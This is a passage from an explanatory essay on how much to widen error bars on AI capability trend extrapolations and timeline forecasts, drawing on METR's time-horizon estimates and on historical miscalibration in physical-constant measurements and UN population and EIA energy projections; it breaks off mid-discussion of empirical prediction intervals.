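# How much to widen the error bars on AI trend extrapolations and timeline forecasts

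## What an error bar on an extrapolation claims and how it can be checked

Extrapolation means fitting a trend to past data and extending it beyond that data. In much AI forecasting, researchers fit a line to the computing power used in training, to test scores, or to the length of the tasks that models can finish, and read off where the line will be in two or five years. Most such forecasts carry an error bar, a range with a stated probability (often 95%) of containing the truth. Researchers have compared the ranges on old physics measurements and old projections of energy use and population with what turned out to be true, and found large misses far more often than the stated probabilities implied. Whether AI forecasts also need wider error bars, and how much wider, depends partly on what their error bars already cover.

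METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that it completes half the time. In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 110 days in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

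Read as a forecast, the 2025 interval was badly wrong. Its doubling times of 171 to 249 days imply that the horizon would grow by a factor of about 5 to 12 over the 20 months between the two publications. Doubling every 3.6 months for all 20 months would have multiplied it by 47.

Kwa and colleagues got the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from one's own data as if it were the whole population. They drew task families at random, then tasks within the families, then runs within the tasks. They did this 10,000 times, refitted the line each time and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore estimates only how different the 2019–2025 trend might have looked if METR had picked other tasks of the same sort, and they did not offer it as a forecast. The later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*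 (2025), extends the trend to a date for one-month tasks and warns that its plot of that date leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

### The slope and the next point

The basic unit for error bars is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a set of values from their average (strictly, the square root of the mean squared distance). If errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation of zero and 95% within 1.96, which is why people often report "plus or minus two standard deviations".

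Fitting a trend brings in two different standard deviations, and people mix them up constantly. Suppose the model is a straight line through points $y_i$ at times $t_i$, with the points scattered around the line by a standard deviation $s$. A confidence interval covers uncertainty about the line itself, either its slope or its height at some date. A prediction interval covers uncertainty about where a single new point will land. With $n$ points, average date $\bar t$ and $S=\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2$, the standard deviations for a future date $t^*$ are

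$$\text{line: } s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{S}}\qquad \text{new point: } s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{S}}$$

The extra 1 accounts for the new point's own scatter. More data shrink the uncertainty about the line towards zero but do not change the 1. Both expressions grow with distance from the middle of the data, because an error in the slope moves the line more the further out it is extended.

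In an invented example, nine models come out at six-month intervals over four years, and their time horizons scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings. Then $S$ is 15, and the standard deviation of the slope is 0.21 doublings a year. Three years after the last model, the line passes through 100 hours. The standard deviation there is 1.07 doublings for the line and 1.33 for a new model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23 to about 430 hours, and the 95% prediction interval from 16 to about 610. Both intervals assume that the trend stays straight.

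The example counts in doublings, that is, on a logarithmic scale, as does nearly everyone who works with AI trends. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on that scale, which makes it simple to fit. The errors are also more uniform. In a note on METR's site, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors puts the typical error bar on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is the same distance on a logarithmic scale whether the horizon is one minute or ten hours, but if the fit were done in minutes, the later models would dominate it.

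### Scoring a miss

Once the outcome is known, the usual score for a forecast is the normalised error, $x$, which is the true value minus the estimate, divided by the stated standard deviation. In the invented example, the estimate for the new model was 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.33 doublings, so the difference is also measured in doublings. If the model manages 1,600 hours, it is four doublings above the estimate, and $x = 4/1.33 = 3$. If it manages only 6.25 hours, it is four doublings below, and $x = -3$. Measured in hours, the errors would be 1,500 and about 94, which would make the forecast look about sixteen times better in the second case, although it was wrong by a factor of sixteen in both.

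Because $x$ has no units, one can pool the misses of very different forecasts, such as those of a particle's mass and a country's coal use. Published ranges first have to be converted to standard deviations, because forecasters use different probabilities. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The middle 60% of a normal distribution extends 0.84 standard deviations on each side of the median, so if the forecast is normal in doublings, its standard deviation is also about 0.84 doublings. The 95% interval would then be roughly 8 to 75 hours.

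How often should large values of $x$ turn up? Under the normal distribution, hardly ever. Real records of error tend to have heavy tails, which means that large misses are much commoner than the bell curve allows. The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter proposed a simple way to describe them. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, supposes that each error is normal but that the true standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. Averaging over many bell curves of different widths gives a distribution whose tail falls off exponentially, far more slowly than a normal one. One number, $u$, sets how much the true widths vary: 0 gives back the normal distribution, and about 1 fits the physical measurements that Shlyakhter studied. Working out the chances for $u = 1$ gives this comparison:

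| Miss larger than | Normal distribution | Heavy tails, $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% (1 in 22) | 25% (1 in 4) |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% (1 in 370) | 11% (1 in 9) |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% (1 in 1.7 million) | 1.8% (1 in 55) |

The two columns differ by a factor of about five at two standard deviations and about thirty thousand at five standard deviations. A forecaster who is overconfident in this way can look fairly well calibrated on ordinary misses and still greatly underestimate the chance of a large one. For the invented model at 1,600 hours, $x = 3$ is very rare according to the normal column but happens to one forecast in nine according to the heavy-tailed column.

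A record of many forecasts also gives a cruder score, coverage, which is the share of stated intervals that contained the truth. Calibrated 95% intervals have 95% coverage. One miss is weak evidence of miscalibration, since one in twenty is expected. Three misses in ten are much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would miss three or more only about once in ninety sets of ten. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, and AI forecasts often aren't. If one new training method speeds up progress on ten benchmarks at once, the ten misses count as something closer to one. This is a large part of the reason to look for a reference class in other fields, whose records are longer and more varied. A reference class is a set of past cases whose errors serve as a guide to the present one.

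Scoring a forecast also requires a true value to compare it with, and AI capabilities can't always be measured well enough to provide one. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. All but the lowest hour of Cotra's middle range was above 16 hours.

### Four sources of error

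Shlyakhter divided measurement errors into random errors, systematic errors and blunders. For an extrapolated trend, it is more useful to separate noise in the data, bias in the measure, a wrong choice of curve, and a break in the trend. Some of these are easier to see in advance than others, and the error bar from a standard fit usually covers only the noise.

Noise comes from having a limited sample. METR has a limited set of tasks and runs each model on each task only a handful of times, so its estimate for any one model is imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is less noisy than the individual estimates because, as Kwa and colleagues explain, a sample of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's estimate and barely changes the slope. The interval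 around the trend still depends on what the forecaster resampled. METR's 2025 interval for the trend came from resampling tasks and runs while keeping the list of models fixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper that extends METR's trend, resamples the models and keeps the tasks fixed, and it states that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's task sample. Both intervals are honest, but each covers only part of the noise.

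Noise shrinks as data accumulate. When METR enlarged its task set, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, as METR (2026) reported in January. Adding tasks doesn't reduce bias, though, if the new tasks share the fault of the old ones. METR grades a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), tested the effect of errors in those times. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because a constant factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and this is a real possibility because in January METR had measured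 human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

A measure can also be biased because it precisely measures something slightly different from what the reader wants to know. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on work from its own office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, and no error bar on that index would have revealed that they fell short of the standard.

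An extrapolation also depends on the choice of curve. METR fits an exponential because, for models up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). It sets aside the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it sees no sign of slowing. This is reasonable but a little uncomfortable, since METR itself points out that the left half of a logistic looks just like an exponential, and that tiny differences in the early data then give very different ceilings. The two curves can't be distinguished until growth starts to slow. Curves that bend upward are as much of a problem. According to the METR author's note, changing the single parameter that sets how much easier each successive doubling gets in one well-known timelines model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding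 from 2028 to 2050.

The measure itself can also make the curve wrong. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the human time it takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and count equally on the published plot. A forecaster who assumes that progress will continue at the same pace from the easier range into the harder one will expect too much.

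A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate of the series. If it comes after the last data point, the existing data can't show it. If it comes just before, it looks like noise. The METR paper of March 2025 contained a hint of such a break: a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, close to the later figure of 3.6 months. Because the short and long fits disagreed, Kwa and colleagues chose not to extrapolate from the short one and collected data on older models to make the fit more stable. That was sound statistical practice with so few models, but it gave a longer doubling time.

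The move from seven months to 3.6 was probably in large part a trend break, but the tasks used to measure the trend also changed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, describes the November update as adding far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR had already said in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The sources of error are hard to separate both before and after the event, which is one argument for judging forecasts by their total error.

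### What forecasters extrapolate in AI

Four kinds of quantity come up repeatedly. The simplest is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, along with the stock of chips that supplies them. Compute grows roughly exponentially, and we can count it at least approximately.

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, from the model's size, training data or training compute. Here the extrapolation is over compute rather than time, so an error bar describes uncertainty about the loss at a given scale, not about when anyone will reach that scale.

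A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Scores cannot pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit S-shaped curves to them. Researchers introduced time horizons partly to avoid that ceiling.

Arrival dates are the most ambitious of the four. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level. It carries the errors of the trends it is based on, plus uncertainty about which point on the trend corresponds to that level. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a distribution can move in a single update. Its milestone is an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. Before November 2026, the member of the group who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR estimated how much AI was already speeding up work at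 one developer, everyone in the group thought 2027 likely.

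## How far physical measurements have missed their stated uncertainties

Nobody can score an AI forecast until its date arrives, and even then the measurement it predicts may be unreliable. Physical constants are easier to check. The speed of light, for example, doesn't change, and each generation of physicists measured it far more precisely than the one before, so we can compare the errors in old values with their stated uncertainties.

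We can't compare a measurement with the true value, because if we already knew the true value, we wouldn't need the measurement. Grégis (2018) calls this the problem of unknowability in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*. In practice, we use a later and much more precise value in place of the true one. Grégis also plots the values of the Planck constant that expert groups have recommended since 1941. The values converge and their uncertainties shrink over the decades, but in several cases the error bars on consecutive values do not overlap.

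### Old values against later ones

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, measured such jumps with a surprise index, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old result, using the standard deviation reported with the old result. About 98% of a normal distribution lies within that range, so well-judged uncertainties would give an index of about 2%. The actual index varied between about 10% and 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*. The heavy-tailed curve with $u = 1$, which Shlyakhter fitted to other physical data, would give about 19%.

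Hammitt and Shlyakhter compare this with experiments in which people are asked for a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity that the experimenter can look up. Typically, 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside the ranges. Physicists reporting on their own instruments did only a little better.

The speed of light is the best-documented case, and it is instructive because the experimenters seemed to have good grounds for confidence. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, follows the measurements from 1935, when Pease and Pearson published the result of an experiment begun by Albert Michelson, to 1942, when the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value. The modern figure is 299,792.458 km per second, which makes it possible to score each of them:

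| Result | Year | Value (km/s) | Stated standard deviation | Normalised error $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson | 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel | 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson | 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommendation | 1942 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |

Three of the four experiments missed by tolerable amounts, but the recommendation, which drew on all of them, had the largest normalised error in the table. Combining independent results reduces random error, but these results were all too low by 16 to 21 km/s, and averaging cannot remove an error that every result shares. Birge also supplied the uncertainty of 6 in the top row, by splitting the 1935 data into good and bad observations and taking the spread of the good ones. Using the spread of all the data, 13.3, would have reduced that miss to about 1.4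 standard deviations.

In 1957, Birge noted that eight earlier results, obtained by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. Birge attributed this to how investigators treat a new apparatus, which at first gives results far from the accepted value. They look for faults until the result comes close to the accepted value, then stop. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect.

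Part of the correction came from engineers running Oboe, a British radar system that guided bombers during the war. They found systematic discrepancies in their distances, which largely went away when they replaced the official speed of light with 299,787.6 km/s. Several new measurements between 1947 and 1950 were close to 299,793 km/s. Slides on the National Academies' site, which redraw Henrion and Fischhoff's graph, show that the recommended ranges excluded today's value for more than two decades.

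Several physical constants have also moved by more than their stated uncertainties since the 1973 review of their values. CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, issues recommended values that physicists everywhere use. Cohen and Taylor (1987), in *The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values Of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, list eight constants with the uncertainty given in their own 1973 review and how far each had since moved. The charge of the electron had a standard deviation of 2.9 parts per million and moved by 7.4 parts per million. The Planck constant had a standard deviation of 5.4 parts per million and moved by 15.2. Six of the eight constants moved by between 2.5 and 3.1 old standard deviations, which makes a surprise index of 75%.

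That figure is misleading, though. The six are tied together by theory, and all of them moved because of one change of 7.8 parts per million in the link between the laboratory volt and the officially defined volt, so it is fairer to count one surprise than six. Cohen and Taylor could have avoided the jump by keeping two measurements that they discarded in 1973 because they seemed to conflict with the rest. In retrospect, they write, the conflict was "comparatively mild". They thought the better data of 1986 made another change of this size unlikely. For the Planck constant they were right, since the value recommended in 2014 was 1.4 of their standard deviations from the 1986 value.

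Shlyakhter used compilations of nuclear and particle physics data to get a larger sample than a handful of famous constants. The data covered the properties of elementary particles, the magnetic moments of excited atomic nuclei, and neutron scattering lengths, which describe how strongly nuclei deflect slow neutrons. Each set contained successive measurements of several hundred quantities.

Shlyakhter counted a comparison only if the new stated uncertainty was at least four times smaller than the old one. The new value can then be treated as the true one, because its own error adds only about 3% to the expected spread of the differences (the square root of $1 + 1/16$ is 1.03). Shlyakhter also dropped every miss larger than ten old standard deviations, to exclude most blunders. Some of the dropped misses were presumably real errors published in good faith, so the remaining data make the stated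 uncertainties look slightly more reliable than they were.

Even so, large misses were far more common than a normal distribution predicts, and the pattern was similar in all three kinds of data, with $u$ close to 1. The experiments used different equipment and theory, so the overconfidence probably comes from how people estimate uncertainty in general.

Overconfidence can persist as a field matures. Shlyakhter compared measurements of the free neutron's lifetime with the weighted average of four measurements from 1990, taken as the true value. The measurements came closer to that value over the years, but their normalised errors (the actual error divided by the stated uncertainty) did not shrink, and many exceeded two. As the experimenters improved their methods, they cut their stated uncertainties about as fast as their actual errors fell, so they remained as overconfident as before. This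 is a single series, but the same pattern is a concern in fields like AI forecasting, where a forecaster with more data and better methods will naturally publish a narrower range.

### Forty-one thousand measurements

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), the largest study of this kind, covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. In these comparisons, several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected value or each other's results. Bailey included only quantities with at least five independent measurements with clear uncertainties, and kept results that their authors later withdrew or amended, reasoning that each had been the best available when it came out.

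Shlyakhter's method would not have worked for all of this. According to Bailey, uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years, so a fourfold improvement takes about 30. In medicine a new trial is usually less precise than the best earlier one. Bailey therefore did without a true value and compared every measurement of a quantity with every other. For two measurements $x_i$ and $x_j$ with stated standard deviations $u_i$ and $u_j$ (no relation to Shlyakhter's $u$), the normalised difference is

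$$z_{ij}=\frac{|x_i-x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2}}$$

If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are normal, $z$ should exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs. A quantity with ten measurements yields 45 pairs, so Bailey gave each of those pairs a weight of 10/45 to keep the most-measured quantities from dominating the results.

The table gives the observed share of differences beyond 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations, and the bound that contains 95% of them. The constants are an extra set of seven, including the speed of light, the Planck constant and Newton's gravitational constant. The stable particles are part of the particle data and are easier to study than the other particles. The key comparisons, in which national laboratories check their measurement standards against each other, are a high-quality part of the interlaboratory data.

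| Data | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | 95% bound | Fitted $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable particles | 9.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Medical | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| All particle data | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Key comparisons | 23% | 13% | 6.2% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| All interlaboratory | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
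| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | infinite |

The last column comes from fitting a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with adjustable tails:

$$p(z)\propto\left(1+\frac{(z/\sigma)^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the middle and $\nu$, the number of degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tails. As $\nu$ grows, the curve approaches the normal distribution. At $\nu = 1$ it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation. Most of the fits gave $\nu$ between about 2 and 3. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding $z$ is proportional to $z^{-\nu}$, so with $\nu = 2$ a miss twice as large is still a quarter as likely. The nuclear data follow this quite well, with 3.3% of differences beyond 5 standard deviations and 0.9% beyond 10.

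Shlyakhter's exponential tail falls faster than that, which matters for very large misses. For elementary particles, Bailey finds that 16% of differences exceed 2 standard deviations and 7.5% exceed 3, while the curve with $u = 1$ predicts 25% and 11%. Beyond 5 standard deviations, however, Bailey finds 2.4%, more than the predicted 1.8%. Bailey notes that every study reporting exponential tails had excluded some of its measurements, and that even these studies found more misses beyond about 5 standard deviations than an exponential allows. The exponential passed Shlyakhter's own formal tests for physical measurements only when everything beyond 4 standard deviations was left out. It therefore describes moderate misses well but probably underestimates how often extreme ones occur.

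The fits also suggest that most stated uncertainties are about right and a minority are much too small. For every group except the interlaboratory data as a whole, $\sigma$ came out between 0.86 and 1.18, so researchers judge the size of an ordinary error fairly well. If they had all understated their uncertainties by the same factor, the differences would have formed a wider bell curve with thin tails. Bailey sees no easy way to tell in advance which measurements are free of this overconfidence.

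Bailey finds that none of the obvious explanations accounts for the heavy tails. The interlaboratory data have the heaviest tails, yet 93% of them were less than 16 years old, so old and sloppy work is not the cause. Publication bias is not the cause either, since producing one false result at 5 standard deviations by selection alone would mean rejecting millions of studies. Physics did no better than medicine when each field's results were compared with their own stated uncertainties. Even important quantities such as the physical constants have heavy tails, although much of the constants' tail comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Without it, the fitted $\nu$ for the constants rises from 1.8 to 3.2.

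The remaining explanation is unsuspected systematic error. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted value, and it took eight years to trace the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. At NIST, the US standards institute, a ring that positioned samples slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of nuclear half-lives. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 standard deviations between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation.

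Experimenters look for hidden errors by repeating a measurement with something changed (the instrument, the time, the subgroup of the data) and seeing whether the results agree. This catches most errors that are much larger than the stated uncertainty, but it often misses errors of about the same size, and it can't catch an error that none of the changes affects. Bailey's model assumes that hidden errors of size $t$ occur in proportion to $1/t^{\alpha}$, and that an error survives if $N$ independent checks fail to reveal it. The result is very close to a Student-t distribution with $\nu = N - 1 + \alpha$. A fitted $\nu$ of 2 to 3 would then mean fewer than four independent checks, however many the experimenters ran. This seems plausible, because checks in one laboratory share people, equipment and theory.

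Great care helps, within limits. When Bailey looked only at physical standards measured by six leading national laboratories, which share methods and compare results regularly, $\nu$ rose to about 10. Bailey estimates that even at this level about 0.1% of results would fall beyond 5 standard deviations, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. The same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had a $\nu$ of about 2.

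### What carries over to forecasts

Shlyakhter's $x$ is closer than Bailey's $z$ to what the reader of a forecast wants to know, which is how far one estimate will be from the truth. Bailey's $z$ measures the distance between two estimates, so any bias they share cancels. For example, no two of the four speed-of-light experiments from 1935 to 1941 differ by more than 0.3 of their combined standard deviations, so they look excellent on Bailey's measure, but they missed the true value by 1.2 to 3.1 standard deviations. Bailey sees traces of the same effect in the physics data, where measurements published close together agree better than those published years apart, and treats the fitted tails as a lower bound on the true ones.

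The right correction also depends on how the stated uncertainty was calculated. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden described experimenters who calculated an error from a series of observations in one laboratory, then found that another laboratory's value differed by a large multiple of it. He remarked that the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones "than the neatness of the laboratory". METR's 2025 interval for the doubling time is a within-laboratory error of this kind, because it came from resampling METR's own tasks and runs. Many of the uncertainties in Bailey's data already included an explicit allowance for systematic effects, so a correction drawn from them would be too small for an interval that comes only from resampling. For a forecaster's subjective range, such as Cotra's for the end of 2026, the correction could be too small or too large, because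 the range already includes some allowance for surprises and the measurement record can't show how much.

Metrologists object to padding error bars. Isaac explains that the international guide on measurement uncertainty rejects adding large arbitrary amounts for unknown errors and recommends listing and justifying each source separately. They have good reason to object, because padding can hide errors. A speed of light of 299,793 km/s contradicted Birge's 299,776 only because Birge had claimed a standard deviation of 4. With a standard deviation of 20, the new result would have looked like an ordinary refinement, and fewer people would have looked for the fault. Grégis describes a long dispute among the physicists who compile the constants over whether stated uncertainties should favour safety or precision. The defenders of precision relied on later work to correct the errors. Physicists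 can wait decades for those corrections, but someone who has to act on a forecast this year cannot. That person has good reason to widen the range for their own use, even if the forecaster was right to publish a narrow one.

Physical constants also don't change over time. The speed of light was the same in 1942 and 1950, so Birge's miss came entirely from measurement. Someone forecasting AI progress can make the same measurement errors when estimating how long a task today's best model can finish, and the growth rate can also change after the last data point, as it probably did after METR's 2025 paper. The physics record therefore bears mainly on the starting point of an extrapolation and the quality of the data behind the slope. Error bars based on that record would probably be too narrow for the forecast itself, and increasingly so the further ahead the forecast reaches. Only records of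 quantities that change, such as a country's population or energy use, can include errors caused by a change in the quantity itself.

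## How energy and population projections compared with what happened

The UN was projecting national populations by the 1950s, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published an *Annual Energy Outlook* nearly every year since 1982. Most of the target dates in the early projections have passed, so we can compare those projections with what happened.

Scoring these projections takes one more step than scoring a physical constant, because neither agency published a standard deviation. Each published a reference projection (the UN calls it the medium variant), a lower one and a higher one, but gave no probability that the outcome would fall between the lower and higher ones.

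### Turning "low" and "high" into a standard deviation

Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval, so that the distance from the reference projection to either end counts as one standard deviation. With a reference projection $R$, a low one $L$, a high one $U$ and a true outcome $T$, the normalised error is

$$x=\frac{T-R}{U-R}\ \text{ if } T>R,\qquad x=\frac{T-R}{R-L}\ \text{ if } T<R$$

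Suppose an agency projects coal use of 100 units, with a low case of 96 and a high case of 106. If the country burns 118 units, the projection misses by 18 units. That is 3 times the 6-unit distance from the projection to the high case, so $x = 3$.

The value of $x$ depends heavily on treating the agency's range as a 68% interval. If the agency had meant its range to contain the truth 95% of the time, the standard deviation would be about half as large, and the same outcome would give an $x$ of about 6. If it had meant 50%, $x$ would be about 2. Shlyakhter argued that forecasters mean their low and high cases to include the majority of possible outcomes, and that any figure above 68% would make them look even more overconfident. In an earlier version of the work, *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* (1992), Shlyakhter and Kammen treated the UN's ranges as 50% intervals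 and still estimated $u$, the measure of overconfidence, at about 3. The agreement between the two versions is weaker than it looks, because the 1992 curve also allowed the true spread to be smaller than the stated one, so the same $u$ meant fewer large misses.

Demographers don't know what probability to attach to the range between their low and high projections either. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* concludes that it is unknown whether users should expect the population to fall within the range 25%, 75% or 99.9% of the time. Several studies it cites found that the US Census Bureau's low and high projections have typically spanned about a two-thirds interval, which gives some support for using 68% in its case.

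The energy ranges are harder to read as probabilities. EIA produces each alternative case by changing one or a few assumptions, such as the oil price or economic growth, and keeping the rest. In reality several things change at once, so outcomes stray further from the reference case than any single alternative case does. EIA also assumes that laws and regulations will stay as they are, which "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error", according to its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) still describes the projections as what the agency believes could happen under specific assumptions.

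A large $x$ in these data is therefore weak evidence that the agencies were overconfident. It measures how far off a reader would be in treating the low and high cases as a forecast range. People who need a forecast will use whatever range they find, as with METR's 2025 interval for the doubling time.

### The projections for 1985 and 1990

Shlyakhter and Kammen (1993), in *Uncertainties in Modeling Low Probability/High Consequence Events*, checked the UN's 1972 projections of national populations in 1985. Of the 164 countries with more than 100,000 people, they kept the 133 whose errors were smaller than ten standard deviations. These errors roughly followed the heavy-tailed curve with $u = 3$. On that curve, about 47% of outcomes are more than two standard deviations from the estimate and 15% are more than five, compared with 25% and 1.8% on the curve for physical measurements. Projections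 for the 37 industrialised countries, whose statistics are generally more reliable, were only slightly better. France's population in 1985 was 5.3 standard deviations below the medium projection.

Projections for the 31 excluded countries missed by up to 300 standard deviations. Some of these countries had gained or lost large numbers of people through migration, often war refugees moving between small countries. In others, the census was unreliable or the government had misreported the numbers for political reasons. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* (Shlyakhter 1993) suggests treating the unexpected migrations as cases where the forecaster used the wrong model. This is a reasonable way to get a clean curve, but someone using a projection can't know in advance whether the model is wrong. A correction based on $u = 3$ is too small even for the data it came from, because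 the $u = 3$ curve puts about one country in forty beyond ten standard deviations and the actual share was nearly one in five.

The UN's central population projections were fairly good. Lutz and Goldstein (2004) write that medium variants have generally been impressively accurate, but they criticise the high and low variants, many of which allow only for uncertainty about fertility. A range that leaves out migration and mortality can be so narrow that a small error in the central projection equals many standard deviations.

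Errors also varied by region. Keilman (1998) reviews earlier studies that found large errors in the UN's projections for regions with fast-growing populations. For developing countries, much of the error came from the figures used for the starting population and for the growth rate just before the projection began. AI forecasters are in a similar position, since they usually start from a rough measurement of the current level and a very high recent growth rate.

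For energy, Shlyakhter and colleagues used projections for 1990 from the 1983, 1985 and 1987 editions of the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which covered 182, 185 and 177 sectors that produce or consume energy. They also dropped the sectors where the projection missed by more than 100 standard deviations. There were 47, 50 and 47 of these, about a quarter of the data each time.

Misses that large are probably due more to narrow ranges than to bad projections. If the low and high cases for a sector are 99.9 and 100.1 and the outcome is 111, $x$ is 110, although the projection was off by only about 10%. In some other sectors the low and high cases were identical, so there was no range to score. These sectors probably didn't depend much on the assumptions that EIA varied, but they did depend on other things.

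The remaining sectors fitted a curve with $u = 3.4$. If that curve is accurate for small misses too, the low-to-high range contained the outcome in about 30% of these sectors and in little more than 20% of all sectors. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues (1994) also tried triangular distributions in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data*. These did even worse than the normal distribution because they give no chance to an outcome outside the range.

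Projections made closer to the forecast year were no better calibrated. The 1987 projections for 1990 had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 ones, but EIA had also narrowed its ranges, so errors that were large relative to the range were about as common as before. Measurements of the neutron's lifetime had the same problem. Projections for aggregated sectors also did no better relative to their ranges than those for single sectors, though one might expect some errors to cancel in the total.

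Shlyakhter concluded that the forecasts were largely independent of each other because the errors were positive about as often as negative, but I don't think that follows. As EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) points out, generation from all sources has to add up to projected electricity demand, so overestimating coal tends to mean underestimating something else. The resulting errors have opposite signs but are closely connected. All three sets of projections were also for the same year, which had one oil price and one level of economic activity. The roughly 180 sectors therefore amount to far fewer than 180 independent tests.

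The 1992 paper by Shlyakhter and Kammen reports a more favourable result when disagreement between forecasters is the measure of uncertainty. They collected 69 forecasts of US energy demand in 2000, published between 1972 and 1989 by environmentalists, the power industry and government agencies. They grouped the forecasts by date and used the spread within each group as its standard deviation. This gave a $u$ of about 1, as good as the physics data. But the year 2000 was still eight years away, so they used the average of eight forecasts from 1990 in place of the true value. Any mistake that the 1990 forecasters shared with earlier ones would not have shown up, so the result probably makes the method look better than it is. The same caution applies to using the spread of expert opinions about AI as an error bar.

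### Ranges built from past errors

A forecaster can avoid the 68% question by ignoring the published range and looking at how far earlier projections missed. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on 18 quantities from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, including prices, production and consumption of oil, gas, coal and electricity. They estimated the size of the errors from 1985 to 2002 data and tested those estimates on the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out the 2009 edition because EIA had revised its reference case without revising the other cases.

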